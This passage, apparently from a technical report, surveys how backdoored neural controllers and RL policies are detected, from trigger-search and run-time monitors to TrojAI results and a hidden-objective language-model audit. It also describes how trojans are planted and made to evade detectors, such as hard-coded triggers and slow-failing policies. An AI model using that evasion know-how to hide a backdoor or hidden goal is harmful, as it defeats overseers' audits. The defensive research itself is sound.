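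The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different networks and attacks. They also come from collections in which a large share of the networks had trojans. If an operator tested 1,000 controllers and only one had a trojan, a 4% false alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

Popovic and colleagues also ran the older methods on newer attacks. One of these, WaNet, warps each picture slightly instead of adding a fixed pattern, so the changed pixels differ from picture to picture. AEVA did little better than chance against WaNet, and B3D did better than chance only on handwritten digits. DeBackdoor separated all the trojaned networks from the clean ones, but its search assumed that the trigger was a warp, with settings in a range taken from the original WaNet paper. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus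 software because it may miss a new kind of trigger until someone adds a suitable template.

Choosing the alarm threshold is also difficult. Popovic and colleagues' standard threshold is a score of 95%. On networks with LIRA, a different trojan that uses faint noise, DeBackdoor's average score was between 59% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the attack's goal, while clean networks averaged 10% to 16%. Some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but 95% would miss many of the trojans. A low threshold causes false alarms in other settings. When the search allowed patches of 10 by 10 pixels on pictures of digits only 28 pixels wide, even clean networks scored nearly 100%, because a patch that large can draw a new digit.

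### Learning from many trojaned networks

Another method, MNTD by Xu and colleagues, uses a meta-classifier, a network trained to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. The defender trains many networks of both kinds, records their outputs on a set of queries, and trains the meta-classifier on those outputs. The meta-classifier then uses the suspect network's outputs on the same queries to predict whether it is trojaned. The defender does most of the work before receiving the suspect network.

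MNTD works only if the networks the defender trains resemble the ones being tested. Popovic and colleagues found that this assumption failed on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, where MNTD did worse than DeBackdoor. An operator could train several hundred pump controllers in a simulator, some with trojans, but the supplier may have used a different network, training method or simulator. The meta-classifier could then misclassify a clean controller as trojaned because its design is unfamiliar. It would also be unlikely to detect a trojan written in ordinary program code, since the controller's outputs would match those of a clean one unless the trigger was present.

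### Substitute triggers and attacks that remove them

A tester does not have to find the exact trigger the attacker planted. Dong and colleagues moved the trigger pixel around the picture in five networks with a one-pixel trigger, and it also worked in many positions where the attacker had never put it. B3D's reconstructed triggers often differed from the originals in both place and pattern. In networks trojaned with LIRA, which adds different noise to each picture, DeBackdoor found fixed noise patterns that worked on many pictures. Hwang and Seok cite a 2026 analysis by Abad and colleagues, which also found that patterns other than the planted one can activate a trojan.

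Substitute triggers make a search easier because they give it more targets. They also make a reconstructed trigger poor evidence of which trigger the attacker intended to use. For example, if an operator finds that an odd pair of pressure readings stops the pump, blocking that pair may not make the controller safe, because the planted trigger may be a different pair.

Two attacks from 2024 aim to remove this advantage. As Hwang and Seok describe them, BELT trains the network to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, and GRASP reduces how far a trigger can deviate and still work. The planted trigger remains effective in both cases, but there are fewer near misses to guide a search. A trigger that must be matched more exactly is also harder to produce through physical equipment, though an attacker who can send digital values avoids this difficulty.

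### From picture classes to pump speeds

Evidence from games suggests that methods of this kind transfer poorly to controllers. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested two optimisation-based defences, Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse, on control policies for games. Both had AUROC scores near 0.5 in the paper's "hard-coded" attack setting. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Guo and Huang note that a trigger in a control task may depend on a sequence of states and actions, whereas most image detectors examine one image at a time.

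Neural Cleanse has also done poorly at repairing policies. After Chen and colleagues used it to repair trojaned Atari players, the Pong player averaged −0.04 with the trigger present and 0.87 without it. Their own query-only search on Atari found coarse regions of the screen that influenced the player's action but did not recover the exact trigger.

The Atari policies receive pictures, but the pump station's controller receives 50 readings and returns one number, the pump speed. This undermines the central assumption of B3D and AEVA, which is that a trojan has a target class. The operator could treat "stopped" and "full speed" as two classes, but then there would be no others to compare them with. Dividing the speed into ten classes does not help much, since a tiny change in one reading can legitimately move the command from one class to the next.

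A small trigger is also no longer a warning sign in a controller. A trigger of 4 by 4 pixels covers 1.6% of a picture 32 pixels wide, but 1.6% of 50 readings is less than one reading. The conventional two-gain law goes to full speed if the tank level alone drops far enough. B3D would therefore find a one-reading "trigger" in this controller, and AEVA would find a very clear peak, even though the controller works as its designer intended.

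With images, the tester also knows the right answer after adding a pattern, because a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. Changing three sensor readings at a pump station describes a different situation, which may call for a different pump speed. A reference controller solves this by supplying a correct command for the altered readings. An annealing or importance-splitting search can then use the difference between the vendor controller's command and the reference command in place of attack success. If the vendor's controller reports its command precisely, this difference varies smoothly, so the operator does not need DeBackdoor's substitute score. Without a reference controller, the operator has to judge commands by their effects in rollouts.

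Steep but legitimate changes in a controller's output can mislead this search. Suppose the reference controller stops the pump when suction pressure falls below 1.00 bar, and the supplied one stops it below 1.02 bar. Between these pressures only the reference controller runs the pump, so the search converges on this harmless difference. The operator can avoid this by comparing each command from the supplied controller with the range of commands the reference gives for pressures within 0.05 bar of the tested pressure. This requires more queries to the reference but no extra queries to the supplied controller. However, it will miss a trojan that only shifts the switching point slightly.

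Having few inputs also helps, because the operator can measure all the slopes directly, without B3D's random masks. Random tests can cover every three-sensor combination with far fewer queries than DeBackdoor uses for one picture class. Guided search is worth the effort mainly for triggers that are too rare for random tests to find but still affect the command when the inputs almost match them. The operator can write templates for such triggers, such as "up to eight readings, each held within 1% of its range", and state in the test report which templates the search covered.

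AEVA's use of labels is still useful for controllers that only switch a pump on or off. The operator takes one recorded state in which the pump runs and one in which it stops, and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find the switching point. This takes about 16 queries for 16-bit readings. By repeating the search between many pairs, the operator can map where the supplied controller switches and compare this map with the reference.

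*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a run-time test that pastes part of a suspicious picture into at most about 30 clean ones. If the classifier gives the same label whatever the background, the pasted part may contain a trigger. The test also pastes parts of clean pictures into the suspicious one and adds noise to it. With 30 clean pictures, 16 region sizes and 16 noise levels, it needs 1,440 queries per picture checked, too many for a sealed unit that must issue a command every second.

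A smaller version of the swap can help after an incident. The operator copies three suspicious readings into 30 recorded plant states and sends each modified state to both the supplied controller and the reference, using 30 queries on each. The reference is needed because a normal reading can also determine the output. Low suction pressure, for example, should stop the pump in nearly all of these states. If the supplied controller stops the pump in all 30 and the reference keeps it running, the three readings are a working trigger, whether or not someone planted it.

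## Experiments with query-only detectors for control policies

A control policy acts over many steps, and the harm from a trojan may appear only some time after its trigger. Researchers have tested two ways to detect these trojans without access to the policy's weights. The first is searching for a trigger in simulation before the policy is deployed, and the second is watching for unusual behaviour while it runs.

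### The trojans in the benchmarks

Many of the tests use BackdooRL trojans. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted them in simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one game, each robot tries to reach a finish line behind its opponent, and in another they wrestle inside a circle. The attacker controls one robot but cannot directly alter what the other one senses, so the trigger has to be something the attacker's robot does. In the main tests, the trigger is that robot standing still for a while.

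To build a trojaned policy, Wang and colleagues trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. A short program switched from the winning policy to the losing one whenever the trigger appeared. They recorded games played this way and trained a single network with memory to imitate them. With the trigger, the trojaned robots' share of wins fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the game. In the race between human-shaped robots, it fell from 47.1% to 9.9%. Without the trigger, the share of games they won was within about one point of a clean robot's in three games and seven points lower in wrestling.

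Wang and colleagues added the imitation step because a user who examined the program would notice the switch. The vendor of a sealed controller can skip this step.

In single-player Atari games, the usual trigger is a small patch of pixels, such as a 3 by 3 square in a corner of the screen. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trigger that would suit a plant better. It sets a chosen state variable to a fixed value and leaves the others alone, which at the pump station could mean a forged suction pressure. The attacker picks the variable with the most influence on the policy, then computes the most effective value. On Pendulum, a standard exercise in which a controller swings up a rod and balances it, this trigger produced the attacker's action up to 97% of the time. An operator can likewise measure which sensors influence the command most and test those more. This won't help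 against a vendor who writes the trojan as program code, because the code can respond to any sensor.

A BackdooRL trigger starts a whole losing policy, which continues after the trigger has ended. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies trojans that tie each trigger to a single action, so the attacker can switch the action on and off at chosen moments. One second at the wrong pump speed hardly changes the tank level, so a search that looks for harm in rollouts could hit such a trigger without detecting it.

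### Training an opponent to find the trigger

In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) search for a trigger by training a second robot to make the suspect lose. (Three of them also developed the image detector AEVA.) The second robot first makes 10 moves, or 40 in the race between four-legged "ant" robots, and earns the negative of the suspect's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's losses, because a triggered policy takes some time to fail.

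In the ant game, a sequence of moves counts as a trigger if the suspect does unusually badly during the pause. To define "unusually", Guo and colleagues run the suspect 500 times against an idle opponent and record its total loss *R*, which is the negative of its reward. The threshold is

median(*R*) + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD(*R*).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the runs from their median. For a bell curve, 1.4826 × MAD equals one standard deviation, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the median. For human-shaped robots, the suspect has to fall over. The probing robot earns 1,000 points for finding a trigger and loses 1,000 if it finds none, and a standard reinforcement-learning method uses these rewards to adjust the probing robot's network.

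A trigger may work from some starting positions and not from others. Guo and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random seeds, each of which fixes one starting situation. They call a policy trojaned if any seed yields a trigger. This criterion classified all policies correctly in a test with 50 trojaned and 50 clean ones per game. By the 3/*p* rule, zero false alarms among 50 clean policies is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

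Single seeds were much less reliable, with a chance of yielding a trigger of at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoid robots. If seeds are independent, a 95% chance of finding a trigger at these rates takes 25 seeds for ants and 7 for humanoid robots. A search with 2,500 rounds of training took about six hours.

Chen and colleagues list PolicyCleanse among the defences that need the model's parameters, but only its repair step needs them. To search for a trigger, it just plays against the suspect policy.

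Guo and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector with a trojan that makes the policy fail more slowly, and it escaped detection in all four games. They consider this a poor choice for an attacker, because the slower trojans caused fewer defeats and took 14% to 59% more steps to cause them. An attacker targeting a pump station may not mind the delay, because a trojan that overfills the tank over six hours still causes a flood, and a detector that watches for 50 seconds would miss it.

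### Tree search over sequences of moves

Chen and colleagues' own method, Plan2Cleanse, replaces the trained opponent with a tree search. The root of the tree is a starting state in the simulation and each branch is a move by the attacker's robot, so every path through the tree is a candidate trigger. Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Follow the tree from the root to a state at its edge.
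2. Choose a new move there. With a fixed probability, draw it from all possible moves. Otherwise draw it from the region around the most damaging move so far, which contains every move closer to that one than to any other already tried in this state.
3. Make the move, let the suspect respond, and continue the simulation to a fixed depth.
4. Score the sequence by the reward the suspect has lost, and pass the highest score back up the path.

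The region in step 2 shrinks as the search tries more moves inside it, so the search closes in on the most damaging move. The search could not try every move because each of the human-shaped robot's moves is a set of 17 continuous numbers, one for each joint.

The program then replays the highest-scoring sequences and accepts those that reliably cause a specified harm. For human-shaped robots, the harm is falling over. For ants, it is a loss above the same four-deviation threshold as in PolicyCleanse, but calculated from 500 random sequences of moves.

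Chen and colleagues also tested a simulated wireless network, in which a learned controller assigns devices to base stations and sets the transmission power. The attacker owns one device and triggers the trojan with a sequence of signals. A trigger counts if it disrupts another device's stable connection. Some of these trojans respond almost every time they receive the trigger, and others only rarely.

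For each setting, Chen and colleagues trained ten trojaned policies. They ran every method with 500 seeds and allowed up to 1,000 simulated episodes per seed. The detection rate is the share of seeds in which a method found at least one working trigger. The last column of the table gives the number of random episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, calculated from the success rate of random moves and assuming every episode has the same chance of finding one.

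| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse | Random episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between ants | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 | 3,400 |
| Race between human-shaped robots | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 | 98,000 |
| Wireless network, trojan responds almost always | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 229,000 |
| Wireless network, trojan responds sometimes | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 | 148,000 |
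| Wireless network, trojan responds rarely | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 | 198,000 |

In the ant environment, PolicyCleanse did barely better than random moves. About one random episode in 1,100 triggered the trojan, so an operator with a fast simulator could do without a guided search. With humanoid robots, Plan2Cleanse almost always succeeded within 1,000 episodes, about a hundredth of the number random testing would need. For the least responsive trojans in the wireless network, running three seeds instead of one would raise the chance of detection from 73.5% to about 98%, if the seeds are independent and the trojans are equally hard to find.

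The limit of 1,000 episodes puts PolicyCleanse at a disadvantage. In its own paper, it reached a detection rate of about 80% for human-shaped robots after 3,000 episodes. Plan2Cleanse averaged 46 simulation steps per trigger found for human-shaped robots, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse, and 384 compared with 1,296 for ants. But 46 steps are fewer than five sequences of ten moves, so that average probably includes many variants of triggers the search had already found.

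The triggers that Plan2Cleanse found were similar to the planted ones but not identical. For humanoid robots, the found triggers had an average distance of 2.5 from a planted trigger, compared with 3.7 for sequences from a clean policy.

When Chen and colleagues ran the full search on clean policies, it found no triggers in any setting. They don't report how many clean policies they tested, so this result doesn't put an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

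The threshold used for the ants could also cause false alarms at a plant. It compares the worst sequence found by a search against 500 random ones, but a search for damaging sequences will find some that are worse than random for clean controllers too. A clean pump controller may cope well with random changes in demand but badly with changes that match its response time. The operator can allow for this by running the same search on the reference controller and using the worst result as the threshold.

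Detection in the wireless network also depended on the network's spare capacity. When devices were close to a base station, their strong signals masked the trojan's effect. For devices at the edge of coverage, Plan2Cleanse had a detection rate of 0.72 and PolicyCleanse 0.40. Starting searches at a pump station when demand is near the pump's capacity or the tank is nearly full may therefore help, because a wrong command would quickly have visible effects.

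Chen and colleagues use a simpler procedure to locate trigger patches on Atari screens. They divide the screen into 49 cells, paint over one cell at a time, and keep the frames in which exactly one cell changes the player's action. That cell contained the trigger in 70% to 94% of these frames, depending on the patch's pattern. The frames came from games in which the attacker was already showing the patch 10% of the time, so the procedure cannot discover a trigger before it appears.

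### Watching for unusual behaviour

PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, is a run-time screen. It learns what a policy does under normal conditions and then gives each step an uncertainty score, using a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that makes predictions from stored examples and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. In the simplest case, with one stored example at distance *d* from the current step, the uncertainty is

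1 − exp(−*d*²/*γ*²),

where *γ* sets how far apart two steps can be and still count as similar. A copy of the stored example scores 0, and a very different step scores almost 1.

To train the model, Guo and Huang collected 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in an environment without triggers. At one step per second, that would be up to 46 days of operation. A network with memory turns the observations and actions up to each step into a list of numbers, so the distance also reflects earlier steps in the episode. The model takes complete episodes as input, but at run time the current episode is unfinished. PolicyGuard therefore completes the history so far with endings from stored clean episodes, calculates the uncertainty for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

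Guo and Huang use AUROC to measure how well the detector separates triggered steps from clean ones. The average was 0.856 over three Atari games with patch triggers and 0.859 over four games between two robots. They used only the first four steps after each trigger. A triggered policy usually needs at least seven to ten bad steps to lose, so an alarm that early would leave some time to intervene.

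They then replaced the learned trojans with hard-coded ones, in which an ordinary "if" statement switches to a failing policy when the trigger appears. PolicyCleanse and B3D did no better than guessing on these, although PolicyCleanse had scored 0.718 on the learned trojans. PolicyGuard still scored 0.868 for patches and 0.878 for moves, because it reacts to what the policy does after the trigger and doesn't have to find the trigger. SHINE also did well, scoring 0.826 and 0.810, but it needs the complete episode before it can flag any step. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari results, even after exchanging emails with its first author.

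Guo and Huang say the search methods failed because hard-coded trojans bypass the policy's learned parameters, but PolicyCleanse never uses those parameters. The search more likely failed because an "if" statement has no effect until its condition is fully met, so the search can't tell when it is getting close to the trigger. Chen and colleagues trained all their trojans from examples, so Plan2Cleanse's high detection rates are weak evidence about trojans that a vendor writes as program code.

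PolicyGuard produces too many false alarms for a controller that acts every second. Against Q-Inception, a newer attack, it caught 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps in both. At that rate, the pump station would get about 8,640 false alarms a day.

The operator could wait for five flagged steps in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to less than one a day, and a trojan that stays active for a minute would still set off the alarm more than 99% of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a burst pipe can last for hours and every step during that time may be unlike the model's training data. The operator would have to measure how flagged steps cluster in clean operation before choosing how many to wait for. Even then, the screen could not distinguish a burst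 pipe from a trigger without further checks.

Guo and Huang also tested trojans whose bad actions stay close enough to normal ones to get an ordinary uncertainty score. The policies learned these trojans only after the attacker had poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and by then their normal performance had dropped sharply. This difficulty would not stop a vendor who hard-codes the trojan, since no network has to learn it.

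### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a similar search from safety engineering. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They received the software as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so they had roughly the same access as the operator of a sealed controller.

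In this method, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the behaviour of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail. It receives the following rewards:

- At each step, log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the chosen disturbance *x* under a model of normal conditions.
- At the end of the run, a fixed bonus if the system has failed.
- If it hasn't failed, −*d*, where *d* measures how far it was from failing.

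Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path to a failure with the highest total is the most probable one. At the pump station, *d* could be the smallest gap between the water and the rim of the tank.

The search chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step and does not need to see or set the internal state. It can return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start, provided the controller can be reset. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that the search may need to look inside the simulated environment, depending on the problem, but never inside the system under test. This suits an operator who owns the simulator but not the controller's code.

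Each round of the search is a complete simulated run, so the total length of the search is the number of rounds times the length of a run. For the pump station, 5,000 rounds of ten minutes are three million steps. These take 35 days on a sealed unit that runs in real time, or 50 minutes with software that runs 1,000 times faster.

A failure found this way does not prove that the controller contains a trojan. Lee and colleagues point out that in many fields some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane so late that no driver could avoid it. At the pump station, a search might combine a long power cut with a burst main, which would empty the tank with any controller installed.

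The probability term also steers the search away from trojans. Once the search has found one failure, it uses the remaining rounds to look for a more probable one, so it will tend to report an ordinary weakness over a rare trigger. But an attacker picks the trigger on purpose, however improbable it is in normal operation. An operator looking for trojans should drop the probability term for anything an attacker could set, such as the target level, and keep it for conditions such as weather and demand.

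### Comparison with a reference controller

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version of the search. It runs two simulations in parallel, one with the system under test and one with a baseline system, and looks for failures that occur only in the first. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was meant to replace. The principle is common in software testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes it as running comparable implementations on the same inputs and treating any divergence as evidence of a potential bug.

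At the pump station, the reference controller serves as the baseline. A power cut combined with a burst main no longer counts as a finding, because the reference controller fails too. Only failures specific to the supplied controller remain.

An operator can compare the supplied controller with a reference controller by outcomes or by commands. To compare outcomes, the operator runs each controller in its own simulation and checks whether each tank overflows. The tank levels in the two simulations soon drift apart, so the controllers may correctly give different commands. To compare commands, the operator gives both controllers the same readings but lets only the supplied controller run the pump. This also catches a single wrong command that has no visible effect on the tank.

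The comparison of commands can go wrong if the reference keeps a running sum of past errors, as the two-gain law does. Suppose the supplied controller holds the tank 2 cm below the target. The reference adds this error to its sum every second but cannot correct the error, so it eventually commands full speed. The operator can prevent this by resetting the sum at regular intervals.

A search for differences will also find harmless ones. The operator can learn how large these can be by running the same search on two trusted controllers, such as the conventional control law and a network trained in-house to imitate it. Differences much larger than those found between the trusted controllers deserve investigation.

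If only the supplied controller fails, the cause may still be a training error. Varying the trigger can help distinguish such an error from a trojan. If the tank overflows after ten moves of the target level, some up and some down, the operator can repeat the test with the same moves in other orders. A controller that merely responds badly to rapid changes should have trouble with several orders, to varying degrees. An overflow after one exact order and normal behaviour after all the others would suggest that someone planted the response. Trouble with several orders would not rule out a trojan, because a learned trojan can also react to sequences that closely resemble its trigger.

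### From games to plants

PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse and PolicyGuard include no tests on controllers for industrial processes, buildings or power grids. Nearly all their evidence comes from Atari games and contests between simulated robots, and the wireless network is the only infrastructure example. Guo and Huang caution that nobody has yet validated their uncertainty score under real conditions, with noisy sensors and equipment that changes over time.

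A game's score records the relevant harm, which is losing, but a plant's reward may leave out some kinds of harm. For example, a search for overflows will not find a trojan that wears out the pump by switching it on and off, or one that wastes 5% of the electricity. The operator therefore has to list the possible harms in advance. The rules for recognising them can be simple, because Plan2Cleanse still found triggers in almost every run when the only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game.

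The search also needs control of the input that carries the trigger. In the robot games, the trigger was a sequence of the opponent's moves, which the search controlled. A plant operator doesn't know whether to vary the target level, the demand, a valve or the clock. Like random tests, the search will miss any trigger in an input that the simulator holds constant.

Searching all 50 readings at once would mean choosing 50 numbers per step, compared with 17 for the human-shaped robot. The operator can instead run a separate search for each input that an attacker could plausibly influence. The target level is a single number per step, so searching it is a much smaller problem than any of the robot games. But separate searches will miss triggers that combine several inputs.

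The games are also much faster than a plant. Plan2Cleanse searched sequences of 10 to 60 steps, which would cover a minute at most at the pump station. If each move holds the target level for 30 seconds, ten moves cover five minutes, but the search then misses triggers that involve faster changes. Running 1,000 ten-minute episodes on a sealed unit takes a week. Searching six inputs with three seeds each would take about four months on the unit, but three hours on a software copy of the controller that runs 1,000 times faster than real time.

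## Experiments on what weights and training data add

A supplier who provides a software copy of a controller can usually provide the network's weights too, and sometimes the training data and code. The simplest benefit is that the operator can read the program and spot code that an ordinary neural network does not need, such as an "if" statement or a signature check. Reese and colleagues excluded trojans in a network's structure from the TrojAI programme for this reason. Most networks follow a well-known published design, and a supplier would have to justify any departure from it.

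Inspection only helps if the inspected file is the one that runs in the plant. An operator can send the same queries to the file and to the sealed unit, but a trojan that exists only in the unit can stay dormant during this comparison, as in any other query test. Loading the inspected file onto hardware that the operator controls is safer. An attacker who expects this has to hide the trojan in the values of the weights.

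### The TrojAI reinforcement-learning rounds

Four rounds of TrojAI tested how well detectors find such trojans in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, research teams received agents with their weights and labels showing which ones had trojans. The teams used these to build detectors, which NIST then ran on agents hidden from the teams. The detectors had full access to the weights of those agents too.

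| Round | Trigger | What the triggered agent does | Labelled agents | Hidden agents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (2023) | Every value in the agent's view multiplied and shifted by fixed amounts | Walks into lava instead of to its goal | 238 | 238 | 1.00 for the best detectors |
| Randomized LavaWorld (2023) | Five lava squares in the shape of a cross | Walks into the cross | 222 | 296 | 0.989 on average, 0.999 for the best team |
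| Colorful Memory (2024) | A pattern of wall colours earlier on the route | Goes to the wrong one of two objects | 48 | 48 | 0.947 on average, 0.981 for the best team |
| Safety Gymnasium (2024) | Moving objects that flank or follow the robot | Drives at an obstacle instead of its target | 80 | 80 | 0.950 on average, 0.999 for the best team |

The averages leave out detectors that missed a minimum standard. Teams could also submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score on the same hidden agents, so some may have tuned their detectors to those agents. The scores are still high despite these caveats. The last round is the closest to plant control because the robot turns continuous sensor readings into continuous wheel commands.

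Simple methods often worked well. One team calculated basic statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of its weights, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.95 in Randomized LavaWorld. The whole LavaWorld test took about ten minutes. In that time, a sealed pump controller could answer 600 queries.

The LavaWorld files average about 0.3 megabytes, enough for roughly 80,000 weights at the usual 32 bits each. Younesi and colleagues' robot controller is close to that size, but it may be a harder case because its network only has to imitate a control law with two gains. Reese and colleagues explain that when a large network does a simple job, a trojan can spread across the spare weights, which makes it difficult to see.

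The detectors were also less accurate on well-trained agents. In Colorful Memory, they correctly classified 94.9% of the agents with lower rewards in clean runs and 85.4% of those with higher rewards. In Safety Gymnasium, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.5% for agents that succeeded in at least 98.5% of runs in one of the test environments. Plant operators would normally accept only controllers that perform well, and these are harder to classify.

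The operator would also need example controllers labelled as clean or trojaned. Another team trained a linear classifier on the weights of small image networks and reached an AUROC above 0.95 with only 20 labelled networks. The team first sorted each layer's weights by size, because two networks can behave identically with their internal units in a different order. On another set of small networks, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. An operator could easily train 20 pump controllers, half of them with trojans, but they would have to resemble the supplier's product closely.

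Weights do not always reveal a trojan, despite the high scores in these rounds. In a round on networks that analyse malware, the better detectors averaged 0.721, and in one on large language models none reached 0.6. According to the final report, a method developed for one kind of AI often fails on another, and adapting methods took the teams significant work. The report describes trigger inversion, which uses gradients to reconstruct the trigger, as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger networks.

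An operator with the weights can also try to repair the controller, though Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the trojan's success rate that disappeared by the share of normal accuracy that remained, so a perfect repair scores 1. In a round on image classifiers, removing suspicious weights scored 0.52, while a method that rejected suspicious inputs scored 0.79.

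### Slopes and value estimates

Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how an agent responds to small changes in what it observes. For a set of clean situations, their detector calculates how steeply each action's score and the agent's estimate of its future reward change with each input. In one LavaWorld example, these slopes discouraged a clean agent from stepping into lava, but not a trojaned one.

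A classifier trained on slopes from labelled LavaWorld agents reached an AUROC of 0.99, and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without further tuning. This transfer matters to an operator who has no labelled controllers for their own plant, although the two tasks are much more similar to each other than either is to pumping water.

The detector computes a controller's slopes from its weights, but an operator can also estimate them with queries. At the pump station this takes 51 queries per situation, so 1,000 recorded situations would take 51,000 queries, or about 14 hours. The controller would have to report its command precisely, and a sealed unit is unlikely to report an estimate of future reward. A hard-coded trojan would not change these slopes, because it does nothing in ordinary situations.

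BIRD, a method that Chen, Guo and colleagues published in 2023, also uses the estimate of future reward. Many training methods produce this estimate with a second network, the value network, which the finished controller does not need. An attacker who plants a trojan during training typically gives a high reward for the bad action whenever the trigger appears. The value network learns to predict that reward, although the real outcome will be poor.

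BIRD therefore looks for a small change to the observations that makes the value network expect as much reward as possible. It then runs the policy in a clean simulator with and without this change and calculates

*φ* = (actual reward with the change − actual reward without it) / largest possible difference.

If *φ* is −0.9 or lower, BIRD reports a trojan. In a clean agent, the change should help or have little effect. The paper reports nearly perfect detection across ten environments and three kinds of attack.

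The search tries random changes and favours those with high value estimates, without computing gradients through the value network. A supplier who refuses to release the weights could therefore still support this test by adding the value estimate as a second output. BIRD's repair step does need the weights, because it retrains the network.

A threshold of −0.9 suits trojans that make an agent lose a game. A trojan that wastes 5% of the pump station's electricity would fall far short of that threshold. The paper advises a more cautious threshold for agents that are not well trained.

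### The same networks with different access

Methods with access to the weights do not always outperform query-only methods on the same networks. B3D, for example, raised fewer false alarms with queries than Neural Cleanse did with full access. TrojAI's second object-detection round, whose networks draw boxes around objects in a picture and label them, allows a broader comparison.

| Detector | Information it uses | AUROC |
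|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion designed for object detection | Gradients and clean pictures | 0.93 |
| Counts of changed labels | Outputs on pictures with candidate triggers | 0.76 |
| Simple statistics | Weights only | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier | Weights only | 0.51–0.56 |
| Weight gradients | Weights and pictures with candidate triggers | 0.51 |

The best detector used gradients to search for an input that makes the network fail. Methods that used only the weights, without this search, did much worse. Counting the labels that a candidate trigger changes requires only the network's outputs and did as well as the better weight-only method, though finding good candidate triggers may require gradients.

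In language models, a method with less access was clearly more accurate. Trojans in these models often make them produce a fixed sentence. BAIT, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams, tries every possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, as it tends to do once it has started a planted sentence. Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the sentence together. BAIT also works on models available only through an online service.

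BAIT succeeds because its designers knew what form the planted behaviour would take. It relies on predicting the next word, so it won't work for a pump speed, which is a single number.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), argues that auditors of AI systems need more than query access. Queries show what a system does only on the inputs tried, and an auditor can't safely generalise from those to the rest. They also show only the combined behaviour of the system's parts, so a filter may hide a fault in the network behind it. Once an auditor finds a failure, queries give little help in explaining or correcting it.

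With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to look for failures, study the network's internal activity, and retrain the network slightly to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Documents and training data show where to look. For the pump station, a training log with no cases of low suction pressure would be a good reason to test those cases first. To address suppliers' worries about trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor could work on the supplier's premises or send computations to a secure interface, without taking the weights away.

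In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This is a single failure, and because the successful teams had both weights and data, the experiment does not show which helped more.

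The object-detection round is consistent with Casper and colleagues' findings on the value of gradients. BAIT and B3D show that a well-designed query method can still beat a poor white-box one. None of these comparisons involves a plant controller. The TrojAI agents are closer to one, but every team had the weights, so the teams' scores do not show how well a query-only detector would have done.

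### Recovering the weights from outputs

An operator who can't obtain the weights may be able to work them out. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov did this for networks made of ReLUs in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and at each kink some unit switches on or off.

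Suppose a controller runs the pump at 100% until the tank level *L* reaches 3 metres, then slows it by 50 percentage points per metre until it stops at 5 metres. Two ReLUs are enough for this:

*u* = 100 − 50 max(0, *L* − 3) + 50 max(0, *L* − 5).

Queries at 1 and 2 metres both return 100. Queries at 4 and 4.5 metres return 50 and 25. The lines through these two pairs of points meet at 3 metres, where one of the units switches on. The slope changes there from 0 to −50, so that unit's weight in the formula is −50.

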